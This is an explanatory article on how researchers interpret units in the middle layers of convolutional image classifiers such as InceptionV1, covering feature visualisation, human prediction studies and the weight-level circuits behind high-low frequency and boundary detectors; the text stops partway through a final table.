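# Boundary and object-part units in the middle layers of convolutional image classifiers

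## What is a unit in an image classifier, and what would make it a boundary or part detector?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". Each layer turns one stack of number grids into another, and the last few layers turn the final stack into class scores. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the layers until the correct class tends to score highest. The training pictures are labelled only with the name of a class, without marking outlines or parts such as heads and wheels.

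A unit, also called a neuron or a filter, is one channel of one convolutional layer. It is a learned filter that the network applies at every position of the image. Its outputs for a given image form a grid, called the unit's activation map, in which high values mark the places where the image matches the filter well. The images that activate a unit most strongly often have something in common. For some units in the middle layers, they show dog heads, wheels, or the line where an animal stops and the grass behind it begins. Whether such a unit counts as a part detector or a boundary detector depends on what its layer can compute and on how strictly "detector" is defined.

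### How one layer turns maps into new maps

Suppose a layer receives two activation maps, each three rows by five columns. Map A has high values where the picture contains fine texture, and map B has high values where it is smooth. For example, the left of the picture could be grass and the right a blurred wall.

| | Map A (fine texture) | Map B (smooth texture) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 4 3 0 0 | 0 0 1 4 3 |
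| Row 2 | 4 3 4 1 0 | 0 1 0 3 4 |
| Row 3 | 3 3 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 3 |

One unit of the layer has a filter with eight weights, covering a window of two rows and two columns on both maps. On map A, the weights are +1 in the window's left column and −1 in its right column, and on map B the signs are reversed. The unit also has a bias of −2, a constant added to every sum.

When the window covers columns three and four of the top two rows, multiplying each value by its weight and adding gives 3 + 4 − 0 − 1 = 6 for map A and −1 − 0 + 4 + 3 = 6 for map B. With the bias, the total is 10. Over columns one and two, where both sides are grass, the total is −1. The rectified linear function (ReLU) then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Sliding the window over all its positions, eight here, is called convolution. The results after ReLU form the unit's activation map,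 which is 0, 0, 10, 0 in the top row and 0, 0, 9, 0 in the bottom one. The unit gives zero everywhere except where fine texture on the left meets smooth texture on the right. If the picture is mirrored, so that the wall is on the left, the whole map is zero.

Max-pooling, which follows some layers, keeps only the largest value in each small block. With 2×2 blocks, the map above shrinks to two numbers, 0 and 10, and the border's exact position within its block is lost.

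In general, unit k has at position p the value

yₖ(p) = max(0, bₖ + Σ wₖ(i, d) · xᵢ(p + d)),

where xᵢ is the i-th input map, d is an offset inside the window, w stands for the weights and b for the bias, and the sum runs over all input maps and all offsets. A typical unit in the middle of a real classifier has a 3×3 window over 256 input maps, and so 2,304 weights, but the arithmetic is the same. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, build on exactly this: if every unit is a weighted sum of earlier units followed by ReLU, then anyone who understands the earlier units has some hope of reading off the weights what the later one computes.

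A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. It grows with depth, and pooling makes it grow faster. Two 3×3 layers in a row cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7 (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels across the receptive field follows a bell curve, and that those with substantial influence fill only a fraction of it.

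### AlexNet, VGG-16 and InceptionV1

Three classifiers recur in this research. The oldest, AlexNet, has five convolutional layers and won the 2012 ImageNet image classification challenge (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Its filters are 11×11 in the first layer, 5×5 in the second and 3×3 in the rest, with pooling after layers one, two and five, according to the Dive into Deep Learning textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. VGG-16, by Simonyan and Zisserman, has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, with 3×3 filters throughout and pooling at the end of each block.

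InceptionV1 is less uniform. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet. It has three ordinary layers followed by nine "mixed" layers, each of which runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling path in parallel and stacks the resulting maps.

| Network | Convolutional layers in order, with the number of units in each |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv1 (96), conv2 (256), conv3 (384), conv4 (384), conv5 (256) |
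| VGG-16 | conv1_1 and conv1_2 (64 each); conv2_1 and conv2_2 (128 each); conv3_1 to conv3_3 (256 each); conv4_1 to conv4_3 (512 each); conv5_1 to conv5_3 (512 each) |
| InceptionV1 | conv2d0 (64), conv2d1 (64), conv2d2 (192), mixed3a (256), mixed3b (480), mixed4a (512), mixed4b (512), mixed4c (512), mixed4d (528), mixed4e (832), mixed5a (832), mixed5b (1,024) |

Units in InceptionV1 are usually named by layer and then channel number, so mixed3b:345 is channel 345 of mixed3b.

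All three networks learned to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 ImageNet classes. AlexNet and VGG-16 each had about 1.3 million training images. Some classes look alike, such as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which Szegedy and colleagues show side by side. About a hundred of the classes are kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues think this is why InceptionV1 has so many units for dog features.

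Which layers count as the middle is a matter of judgment. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues call mixed3b early and mixed4c "mid-late". Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that the first two layers of AlexNet match object parts poorly, and compared networks on the later layers only. A workable definition of the middle layers is conv3 to conv5 in AlexNet, conv3_1 to conv5_3 in VGG-16 and mixed3a to mixed4e in InceptionV1.

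The filter sizes and strides determine how much of a 224-pixel-wide image can affect a unit in these layers. The receptive field is 99 pixels wide in AlexNet's conv3 and 163 in conv5. In VGG-16, it grows from 40 pixels in conv3_3 to 196 in conv5_3. In InceptionV1, it is 59 pixels in mixed3a and 91 in mixed3b, and by mixed4b it is wider than the image. A field of that size contains a dog's whole head and often the whole dog, so we cannot tell from a strong response alone which pixels caused it.

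### What should count as a detector

The idea that these layers contain part detectors came from visualisations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a random subset of units in a network much like AlexNet. For each unit, they showed the nine strongest responses in a set of validation images, projected back onto the pixels. In layer 4 they pointed out one unit for dog faces and another for birds' legs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also trace the idea to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), although that paper visualises class scores, not middle-layer units. (Both works went online late in 2013; later papers date them to 2014.) Their findings fit what Distill, the online journal that later published much of the work on InceptionV1, calls the original narrative of deep learning, in which each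 layer combines features from earlier layers into more abstract ones. The findings also relied on the researchers' own interpretation of the images by eye, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies as a weakness of visualisation generally.

Nine pictures leave open whether a unit detects boundaries or only brightness edges. An edge is any place where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, such as the side of a zebra's stripe or of a shadow on a road. A boundary is where one object ends and another object or the background begins, and brightness may hardly change there, as when a grey cat lies on a grey sofa. A boundary detector must therefore combine several cues, such as colour, texture and focus, and its output must stay low on stripes and shadows. The toy unit above fails this test because it responds to one cue in one direction, and its output would be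 just as high inside a single object, such as where a woollen sleeve meets a silk cuff. InceptionV1 contains real units of this kind, called high-low frequency detectors, which Olah and colleagues describe as one of several heuristics for finding boundaries.

A semantic part is a region of an object that people have a name for, such as a head, a leg or a wheel. Training favours any image patch that recurs in a class and helps to tell it from other classes, whether or not the patch is a semantic part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues distinguish the two, and some of the patches they found have no common name, such as the bottom of a bicycle wheel, a bird's wing together with its tail, and patches that lie half on a part and half on the background. A unit that responds to such a patch is not a part detector, even if it responds very consistently and helps classification a lot.

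A unit may not be a head detector even if the images that produce its highest outputs all show heads. Suppose a test set contains 500 heads, and the unit fires (gives a high output) at 300 of them and at 700 other places. Its recall, the share of heads at which it fires, is 60 per cent. Its precision, the share of its firings that land on heads, is 30 per cent. If its nine highest outputs all fall on heads, a display of those nine will still look flawless. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues require both high recall and few false positives, and they suggest that earlier researchers sounded so confident because they saw only a few strong activations. In their own tests on AlexNet, they found that for many parts, some combination of units fired on more than half of the instances but also fired frequently on other regions.

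The choice of test pictures also matters. One AlexNet unit in the same study responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Someone who tested it only on cars would conclude that it was a wheel detector.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

"This unit detects heads" can mean that the unit responds to heads, that it represents heads, or that the network uses it to recognise objects that have heads. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

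The claim about response, that heads raise the unit's output, is the most modest. Experimenters can establish it by recording the unit's activations over many images with and without heads, or by using drawn or rendered images whose content they control. Feature visualisation, which optimises an image from noise to raise the unit's output, helps to show that the link is causal.

A unit represents heads if its value stands for heads and not for something that usually appears with them. Fur and dogs usually appear together in photographs, so a fur unit will look like a dog unit on almost any collection of photographs. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between a texture detector that correlates with an object and a detector of the object. Pictures that show one without the other, such as a fur rug or a hairless dog, help to tell the two kinds of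 detector apart. The weights also help, because a unit that takes input from units for eyes above a snout is a better candidate for an object detector than one that takes input from fur units alone.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain units in mixed3b, called curve detectors, respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. Several of these arguments go well beyond collecting strong responses. When they rotated an image, the output of one unit fell as the output of the unit for the next orientation rose. They read from the weights how earlier units combine to form a curve, and checked that later units that use the curve detectors' output detect circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves. They also built a replacement by setting all its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still grant that some rare stimulus of a different kind might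 activate the units. Few of the units called part detectors have been tested nearly as thoroughly.

Neither response nor representation settles whether the network uses the unit. Later layers may give a perfectly good head unit very little weight, and a unit that responds to nothing nameable may contribute a lot to a class score. Finding out takes an intervention. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran each image of a class through the network and recorded the class score sᵢ. Then they set the whole activation map of unit j to zero, which is a form of ablation, and recorded the new score sᵢʲ. The average loss over all N images of the class,

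δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ),

measures how much that class's score depends on the unit. A unit can have a large δ for one class and almost none for another, so the claim is incomplete until it names the class.

Zeiler and Fergus had already found a case where the strongest unit's response did not match what the classifier relied on most. They slid a grey square over a picture of a car and recorded, for each position, the class score and the output of the layer-5 unit with the strongest response. That unit responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Even this does not show that the network relies on a wheel unit, because covering the wheel hides it from every unit at once.

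## How do researchers find out what a unit responds to?

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually start with images that activate it strongly. They can search for such images in a large set of photographs or have an algorithm make one pixel by pixel, which is usually called feature visualisation or activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed a method that much of the later work on InceptionV1 relies on.

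### Making an image from noise

Training changes a network's weights while the images stay the same. In feature visualisation the weights stay fixed and the algorithm changes the image. It needs a number to maximise. For unit k, this can be the value yₖ(p) at a single position, or the average over all P positions of the activation map,

A(x) = (1/P) Σ yₖ(p),

where x is the image. The average rewards the unit's preferred pattern wherever it occurs, so in early layers the result looks like wallpaper, with one small motif repeated across the picture. From about mixed4c on, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends also looking at images made for a single position, because the patterns become complex.

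The algorithm starts from random noise. It computes the gradient of A, which gives for every pixel and colour how much A would rise if that value went up slightly. Then it moves the whole image a small step in that direction,

x ← x + η ∇ₓA(x),

where η is the step size, and repeats this many times. The toy unit from the previous section shows what the gradient does. Where that unit fires, raising a fine-texture value under a weight of +1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising one under a weight of −1 lowers it by 0.1. Repeated steps would therefore add fine texture on the left of the window and remove it on the right. In a real network, the same calculation runs back through all the earlier layers until it reaches the pixels.

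If researchers optimize an image to activate a unit without further constraints, the result is full of fine, meaningless noise to which the unit responds very strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate this noise to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They say they don't fully understand why the noise forms. Pooling and strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) seem to be part of the cause, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it passes back through them. Max-pooling, for instance, passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each block.

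Researchers have tried many ways to suppress the noise:

- **Frequency penalties** lower the score of an image whose neighbouring pixels differ a lot, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress real edges, which is a drawback when the unit may be a boundary detector.
- **Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. Noise that works only at one exact alignment with the filters stops working, while an eye or a curve survives.
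- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to say whether a detail comes from the unit or from the generator.

Another remedy is to change how the algorithm represents the image. In a Fourier parametrisation, the image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the algorithm adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and also separated colours that tend to vary together in photographs. The best possible image stays the same, but the algorithm takes a different path towards it, and fine noise builds up more slowly. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also leads to more natural-looking images.

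The full method combines the Fourier parametrisation with random transformations and takes 2,560 steps. At each step, the algorithm pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

Generating an image by optimization separates the features that cause a unit to respond from those that merely appear alongside them, such as fur from dogs, because the algorithm adds only what raises the unit's output. The constraints on the optimization weaken this argument somewhat, because they also influence what appears in the image.

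### The diversity term

Gradient ascent produces one image at a time, and a unit may have several preferred stimuli. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image a, they compute a table of numbers called a Gram matrix, whose entry for units i and j of a layer is

Gᵃᵢⱼ = Σ yᵢ(p) · yⱼ(p),

with the sum over all positions p. The entry is large when the two units fire strongly in the same places. The matrix describes which textures and shapes occur together in the image, without recording where. The diversity term is then

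D = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gᵃ, Gᵇ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two matrices that are proportional to each other and 0 for two with nothing in common. The algorithm maximises D together with the units' activation.

The ordinary visualisation of mixed4a:143 contains two eyes and downward-curving edges and looks like the top of a dog's head, which suggests that the unit detects an object part. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. The main feature they share is the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed that the unit responds to this texture, and one that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

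For mixed5a:9, the diversity term produces images of several kinds of ball, which still fit one description. For mixed4e:55, it produces images of cats, foxes and cars. That unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

The diversity term makes the images differ from one another, which can add unrelated details. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give eyes as an example, so an eye in one of several diverse images is weak evidence that the unit detects eyes. The term can also divide a category unnaturally, for example by mixing golf balls and tennis balls, which a person would keep apart.

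### Dataset examples

To collect dataset examples, researchers run many images through the network, record the unit's output for each, and sort the images by output. They then show the top images, or crops around the position where the output was highest. These are real pictures, so no constraint has shaped them, but objects and parts that often appear together again make it hard to tell which one the unit responds to. The top few images can also all seem to show the same thing even if the unit often responds to other things, as the head unit in the previous section does.

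Dividing the range of a unit's outputs into bands and drawing random images from each is safer than looking only at the top images. If a unit detects heads, the middle bands should contain heads that are blurred, tilted or partly hidden. A unit whose middle bands contain tyres and teapots is not a head detector, even if its top images all show heads. For the curve detectors in mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found that images with moderate outputs mostly showed imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle, as expected if the units detect curves.

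A weak output adds little to the sums in the next layer, and max-pooling often discards it, so a few odd pictures in the lowest band matter less than a few near the top.

Checking the photographs matters more in deeper layers. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, units that react to several unrelated concepts start to appear in mixed4d. One unit in mixed4e reacts to turtle shells, as its visualisation suggests, but it also reacts to fretted instruments. By mixed5b, most visualisations are collages that make little sense on their own.

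### Synthetic stimuli and tuning curves

Drawn or rendered images make it easy to change one property and keep the rest the same, which is hard to do in a photograph. For example, an experimenter can draw an arc, rotate it in small steps, and record the unit's output at each angle. The graph of output against angle is called a tuning curve. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long used it to study single cells in the visual system.

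Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors on drawn curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The detectors fired only near the expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their output is slightly higher when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, and when the two sides of the curve have different colours.

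Tuning curves are more informative for a family of units than for one. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for an arc at 0 degrees and its neighbour has an activation of 0. At 20 degrees both activations are 5, and at 40 degrees the first unit's is 0 and its neighbour's is 10. This pattern suggests that the two units measure the same property at different angles. Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors together cover all 360 degrees.

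Other units require more elaborate test images. Experimenters can test high-low frequency detectors by rendering images with fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a unit that seems to detect dog heads from any angle by rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many directions. The obvious way to test a boundary detector would be to vary brightness, colour, texture and focus separately. Experimenters learn only about the properties they thought to vary in these tests.

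### The seven tests for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for curve detectors. The first three use visualisation, photographs and drawn images. The fourth is joint tuning, in which they rotate photographs and follow the outputs of the whole family of curve detectors. The last three use the weights, which a later section discusses in detail. None of the seven is specific to curves, and each leaves a different gap in the evidence.

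| Test | A good result counts against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The unit responding only to things that accompany curves in photographs | A different stimulus that gives weaker outputs; distortion by the constraints |
| Dataset examples across the range | A common second stimulus in natural images | A companion of curves causing the response |
| Synthetic examples | Straight lines, corners or a particular background causing the response | Responses to anything that nobody drew |
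| Joint tuning | The units of the family detecting unrelated things | A companion that rotates along with the curve |
| How the unit is built | A computation that has nothing to do with curves | A combined effect of many small weights |
| How later units use it | The unit's output serving some other purpose in the next layers | The output having little effect on any class score |
| Hand-written weights | The proposed computation being too simple to produce the behaviour | The trained unit doing something else as well |

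Together, the tests provide much stronger evidence than any one alone because they mostly have different gaps. If the curve detectors really responded to something that often appears with curves, the photographs might not show this, but the drawn arcs would, because they don't contain it. If the detectors also responded to something nobody thought to draw, the photographs would probably include it, unless it was rare.

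Tests based on weights also have limits. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they also saw many small weights whose role they did not understand. Many units in InceptionV1 also come after a narrow layer of 1×1 filters. To make the connections readable, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. Hand-written units are a useful check on the whole account, since a serious mistake would probably show up in their behaviour. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), hand-written units approximate the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

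Drawing good test images becomes laborious for units that respond to heads or cars, but Olah and colleagues expect the weights to remain easy to inspect. They also consider feature visualisation and dataset examples together to be quite a strong argument already. This claim is more debatable because it assumes that people who look at these images correctly infer what the unit responds to.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

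Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either optimised images or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which was which, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

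The first experiment had ten participants and used photographs as a simple baseline that feature visualisation was expected to beat. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with optimised images, and close to chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

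A second experiment, with 23 participants, tested some possible explanations. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Photographs still did better, at 73 per cent to about 65, when participants saw only one strongly activating image instead of eighteen references. In the first experiment, units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable were slightly easier than random ones, but not significantly so. This result is evidence against the common suspicion that published examples are far better than the average unit.

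Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a unit is to understand what it does with natural images. A more serious problem is that people can do the task without knowing what causes the response. Someone who sees nine dogs among the references will pick the photograph with a dog, whether the unit responds to fur, eyes or whole heads.

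Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does require it. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and covered part of each with a 90×90-pixel square. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the unit's output most, and in the other, where it left the output highest. Participants had to choose the copy that produced the higher output. If a unit responds to a dog's head, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible.

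The study recruited 323 people online. As references, different groups saw optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or nothing at all. People were right 60 per cent of the time without references and about 67 per cent with optimised images, and the other kinds of reference gave almost the same result as optimised images. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Ignoring the unit and always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time.

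These numbers are evidence against the claim that optimised images are especially good at revealing causes, but they don't show that the images contain no causal information. The square covers about a sixth of a 224×224 image, so it often hides an eye and the rest of the head together, and the experiment provides little evidence about finer distinctions. People also did better when the two copies differed more in their effect on the unit.

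InceptionV1 is an old and fairly small network. Larger ones might have clearer units, because a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore repeated the first kind of task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

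With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. Units within the same network varied considerably in how easy they were to interpret, but their depth usually did not predict this.

In the same study, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's outputs, but kept the same references. Accuracy dropped sharply even at this first step, and with optimised images it fell close to chance. The outputs tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the researchers see no reason to think that the units do something different there. Learning to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly had taught people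 rather little about its ordinary behaviour, which is direct evidence for sampling images across the whole range of outputs.

### Visualisations that mislead

Even a clear visualisation can be misleading about what a unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

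Their first method relies on the fact that optimised images are easy to tell from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small classifier whose output e is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. Then they combined it with two existing units, one for feathers with output f and one for donuts with output d. The new unit computes

max(0, d − M·e) + max(0, f − M·(1 − e)),

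where M is a very large number. For a photograph, e is 1, so the first term is zero and the unit's output is f. During feature visualisation, e is 0, the second term vanishes and the output is d. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and could make the units' visualisations show any image they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method needs no classifier and instead adds filters that stay inactive on photographs and become active only at the much higher outputs that optimised images usually produce. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

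Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such contrived networks, and Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly as a proof of concept. Someone who inspected the weights would also have a good chance of finding the additions. The danger is greatest for an auditor who trusts the visualisations of a network that somebody else built.

Geirhos and colleagues propose a different check for networks that nobody has tampered with. If a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations in each layer of InceptionV1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only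 in the last third.

A defender of feature visualisation can question how much this check shows about the middle layers, because it used visualisations of whole classes, made for the last layer, rather than of single units for eyes or boundaries. Photographs of the same class also share backgrounds, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, which a good visualisation need not include. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features may differ, but expect the layers that respond to object parts to agree. That expectation is fair, and the low scores in much of the middle of the network remain a problem for the method.

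Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, given only the images with a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and the outputs themselves, no method can guarantee a better prediction for other images than always guessing the midpoint between the two outputs. For example, two units might both give 1 for the same perfect head and 0 for the same blank image, but for a half-hidden head one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their visualisations can be identical, so nobody could use them to tell which unit is which. The proof applies to neural networks in general, including trained ones. Such guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the output is a straight-line function of a single number.

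The theorem shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work, and the method may still work most of the time. Participants scored 82 per cent with optimised images, so they learned something from them. But both the theorem and the human experiments point to the same weakness, since accuracy fell sharply when the test images were less extreme.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that dataset examples can also be manipulated, as Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024.

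## Which units respond to object boundaries, and how are they computed?

The best-documented boundary detectors in InceptionV1 are in mixed3b. Only four layers come before it, so researchers can follow the computation through the weights from simple filters to boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in Distill's Circuits series, gives mixed3b:345, mixed3b:376, mixed3b:368 and mixed3b:151 as examples. A related unit, mixed3b:314, responds to double boundaries.

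These units resemble edge detectors and get some of their strongest inputs from edge detectors in earlier layers. But unit 345, which responds to vertical boundaries, also has strong inputs from units that detect colour contrast, line endings and changes in texture, all of which can mark the edge of an object. Line endings can do so because, for example, the stripes on a sofa stop where a cat lies in front of them. The texture inputs, which the Circuits researchers traced in the most detail, come from the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a.

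### From textures to high-low frequency detectors

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how quickly it varies across the image. Close-up grass has a high frequency, and a blurred wall has a low one. Fifteen of the 256 units in mixed3a fire when one side of their receptive field has high frequency and the other has low frequency. Christopher Olah noticed them first. The Circuits researchers had not expected to find them, whereas curve detectors had seemed natural for a vision system.

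The researchers tested the fifteen units in three of the ways described in the previous section. Feature visualisations showed a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, and this contrast remained when they added the diversity term. The photographs that activated mixed3a:136 most strongly included the latticework of a microphone and the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, both in focus against a blurry background. For the tuning curves, the researchers varied the rotation of the rendered images and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

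A unit could get its preferred direction in two ways. Its inputs might already have a direction, for example if conv2d2 contained cruder texture-contrast units that mixed3a refined. Or its inputs might respond to texture regardless of direction, in which case the unit's direction would come entirely from how its weights on those inputs vary across the window.

The weights support the second account. Most of the large weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a:110 follow one of two patterns. Some conv2d2 units have positive weights on the left of the window and negative weights on the right, and others have the reverse. The toy unit in the first section had the same arrangement, with one map for fine texture and one for smooth. The researchers found the same two groups of conv2d2 units feeding the other high-low frequency detectors, in a different spatial arrangement for each. One group responds to fine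 textures in general and the other to smooth ones.

### Reducing the weights to two factors

Groups that someone picks out by eye may be partly imaginary, so the researchers also factorised the weights. Let wₖ(i, d) be the weight from conv2d2 unit i to detector k at offset d in the window. The factorisation approximates all these weights as

wₖ(i, d) ≈ hᵢ · sₖ(d) + lᵢ · tₖ(d).

The numbers hᵢ and lᵢ measure how strongly unit i belongs to each of two groups. They are the same for every detector and cannot be negative. The numbers sₖ(d) and tₖ(d) are detector k's weights for the two groups at each position in the window, and they can have either sign. The method is called one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation because only hᵢ and lᵢ have to be non-negative.

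The approximation describes the fifteen detectors' 25,920 weights with 654 numbers, 384 for the groups and 270 for the spatial patterns. Each detector has 1,728 weights because it takes input from a 3×3 window over the 192 units of conv2d2.

To see what the two groups respond to, the researchers made feature visualisations of each weighted combination of units. One was a generic high-frequency image and the other a generic low-frequency one. They then showed the network images with a single frequency throughout, at many rotations. Rotation had little effect on either combination, and each responded to the expected end of the frequency range. The groups are therefore unlikely to be responding to particular textures, such as grass or mesh, that happen to be fine or smooth.

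The spatial patterns turned out to be close to mirror images, with tₖ(d) ≈ −sₖ(d). If H(p) is the total output of the fine-texture group at position p, weighted by hᵢ, and L(p) is the same for the smooth group, the sum that detector k computes is roughly

Σ sₖ(d) · [H(p + d) − L(p + d)].

The bracketed term measures how fine the texture is at one place. The detector sums this measure across its window, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so it responds to the difference in fineness between the two sides.

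InceptionV1's design may make this result look neater, because the narrow layer of 1×1 filters before the 3×3 filters of mixed3a already limits the weights to a few combinations. The researchers found similar factors in networks without such a layer, which suggests that the architecture is not the only reason. They don't report how much of the weights the two factors fail to capture.

The fine-texture group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear on the fine side of the visualisations. The unit conv2d2:181 detects texture contrast and already has its own spatial structure. Its weights to mixed3a:70 follow the pattern for fine texture, whereas they should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window if mixed3a:70 relied on that structure. The detector therefore seems to use conv2d2:181 as one more source of evidence for high frequency.

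### A change of texture is not always a boundary

High-low frequency detectors often fire at the edge of an object, because photographers tend to focus on the subject and leave the background blurred. But they also fire at places that are not the edge of an object in the scene, such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, or at the text of a watermark. They also miss boundaries between two equally fine or equally smooth regions, such as two blurred walls. For these reasons, the Circuits researchers classify them separately from boundary detectors.

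The boundary units in mixed3b improve on high-low frequency detectors partly by ignoring which side has the finer texture. Unit 345 has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors for a vertical change in either direction. A dog against a blurred hedge and a smooth ball against grass therefore affect it similarly, as do their mirror images.

This works because of the ReLU. Suppose that d is the fineness on the left minus the fineness on the right. One detector outputs max(0, d) and its opposite outputs max(0, −d). Since at most one of them is above zero, adding them gives

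max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|,

the size of the change without its direction. If the outputs could go below zero, adding d and −d would always give nothing. Units in conv2d1 achieve something similar for brightness by combining edge filters of opposite sign, and so respond to an edge whichever side is lighter.

A network can still be sensitive to the direction of contrast even if the units in one layer are not. Image classifiers perform poorly on photographic negatives, in which light and dark are swapped. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) attributes this partly to the networks conflating shape with colour.

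### Adding up the cues

A unit can combine weak evidence by adding its inputs. For example, suppose a vertical boundary unit has five inputs at one position, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −5. Its output is the sum of the inputs minus 5, or zero if that is negative. The real units have many more inputs, with different weights at each place in the window.

| Place in the picture | Brightness edge | Colour contrast | Fine left, smooth right | Smooth left, fine right | Line endings | Output |
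|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a shadow on a road | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woollen sleeve meeting a silk cuff of the same colour | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown dog in front of a blurred green hedge | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
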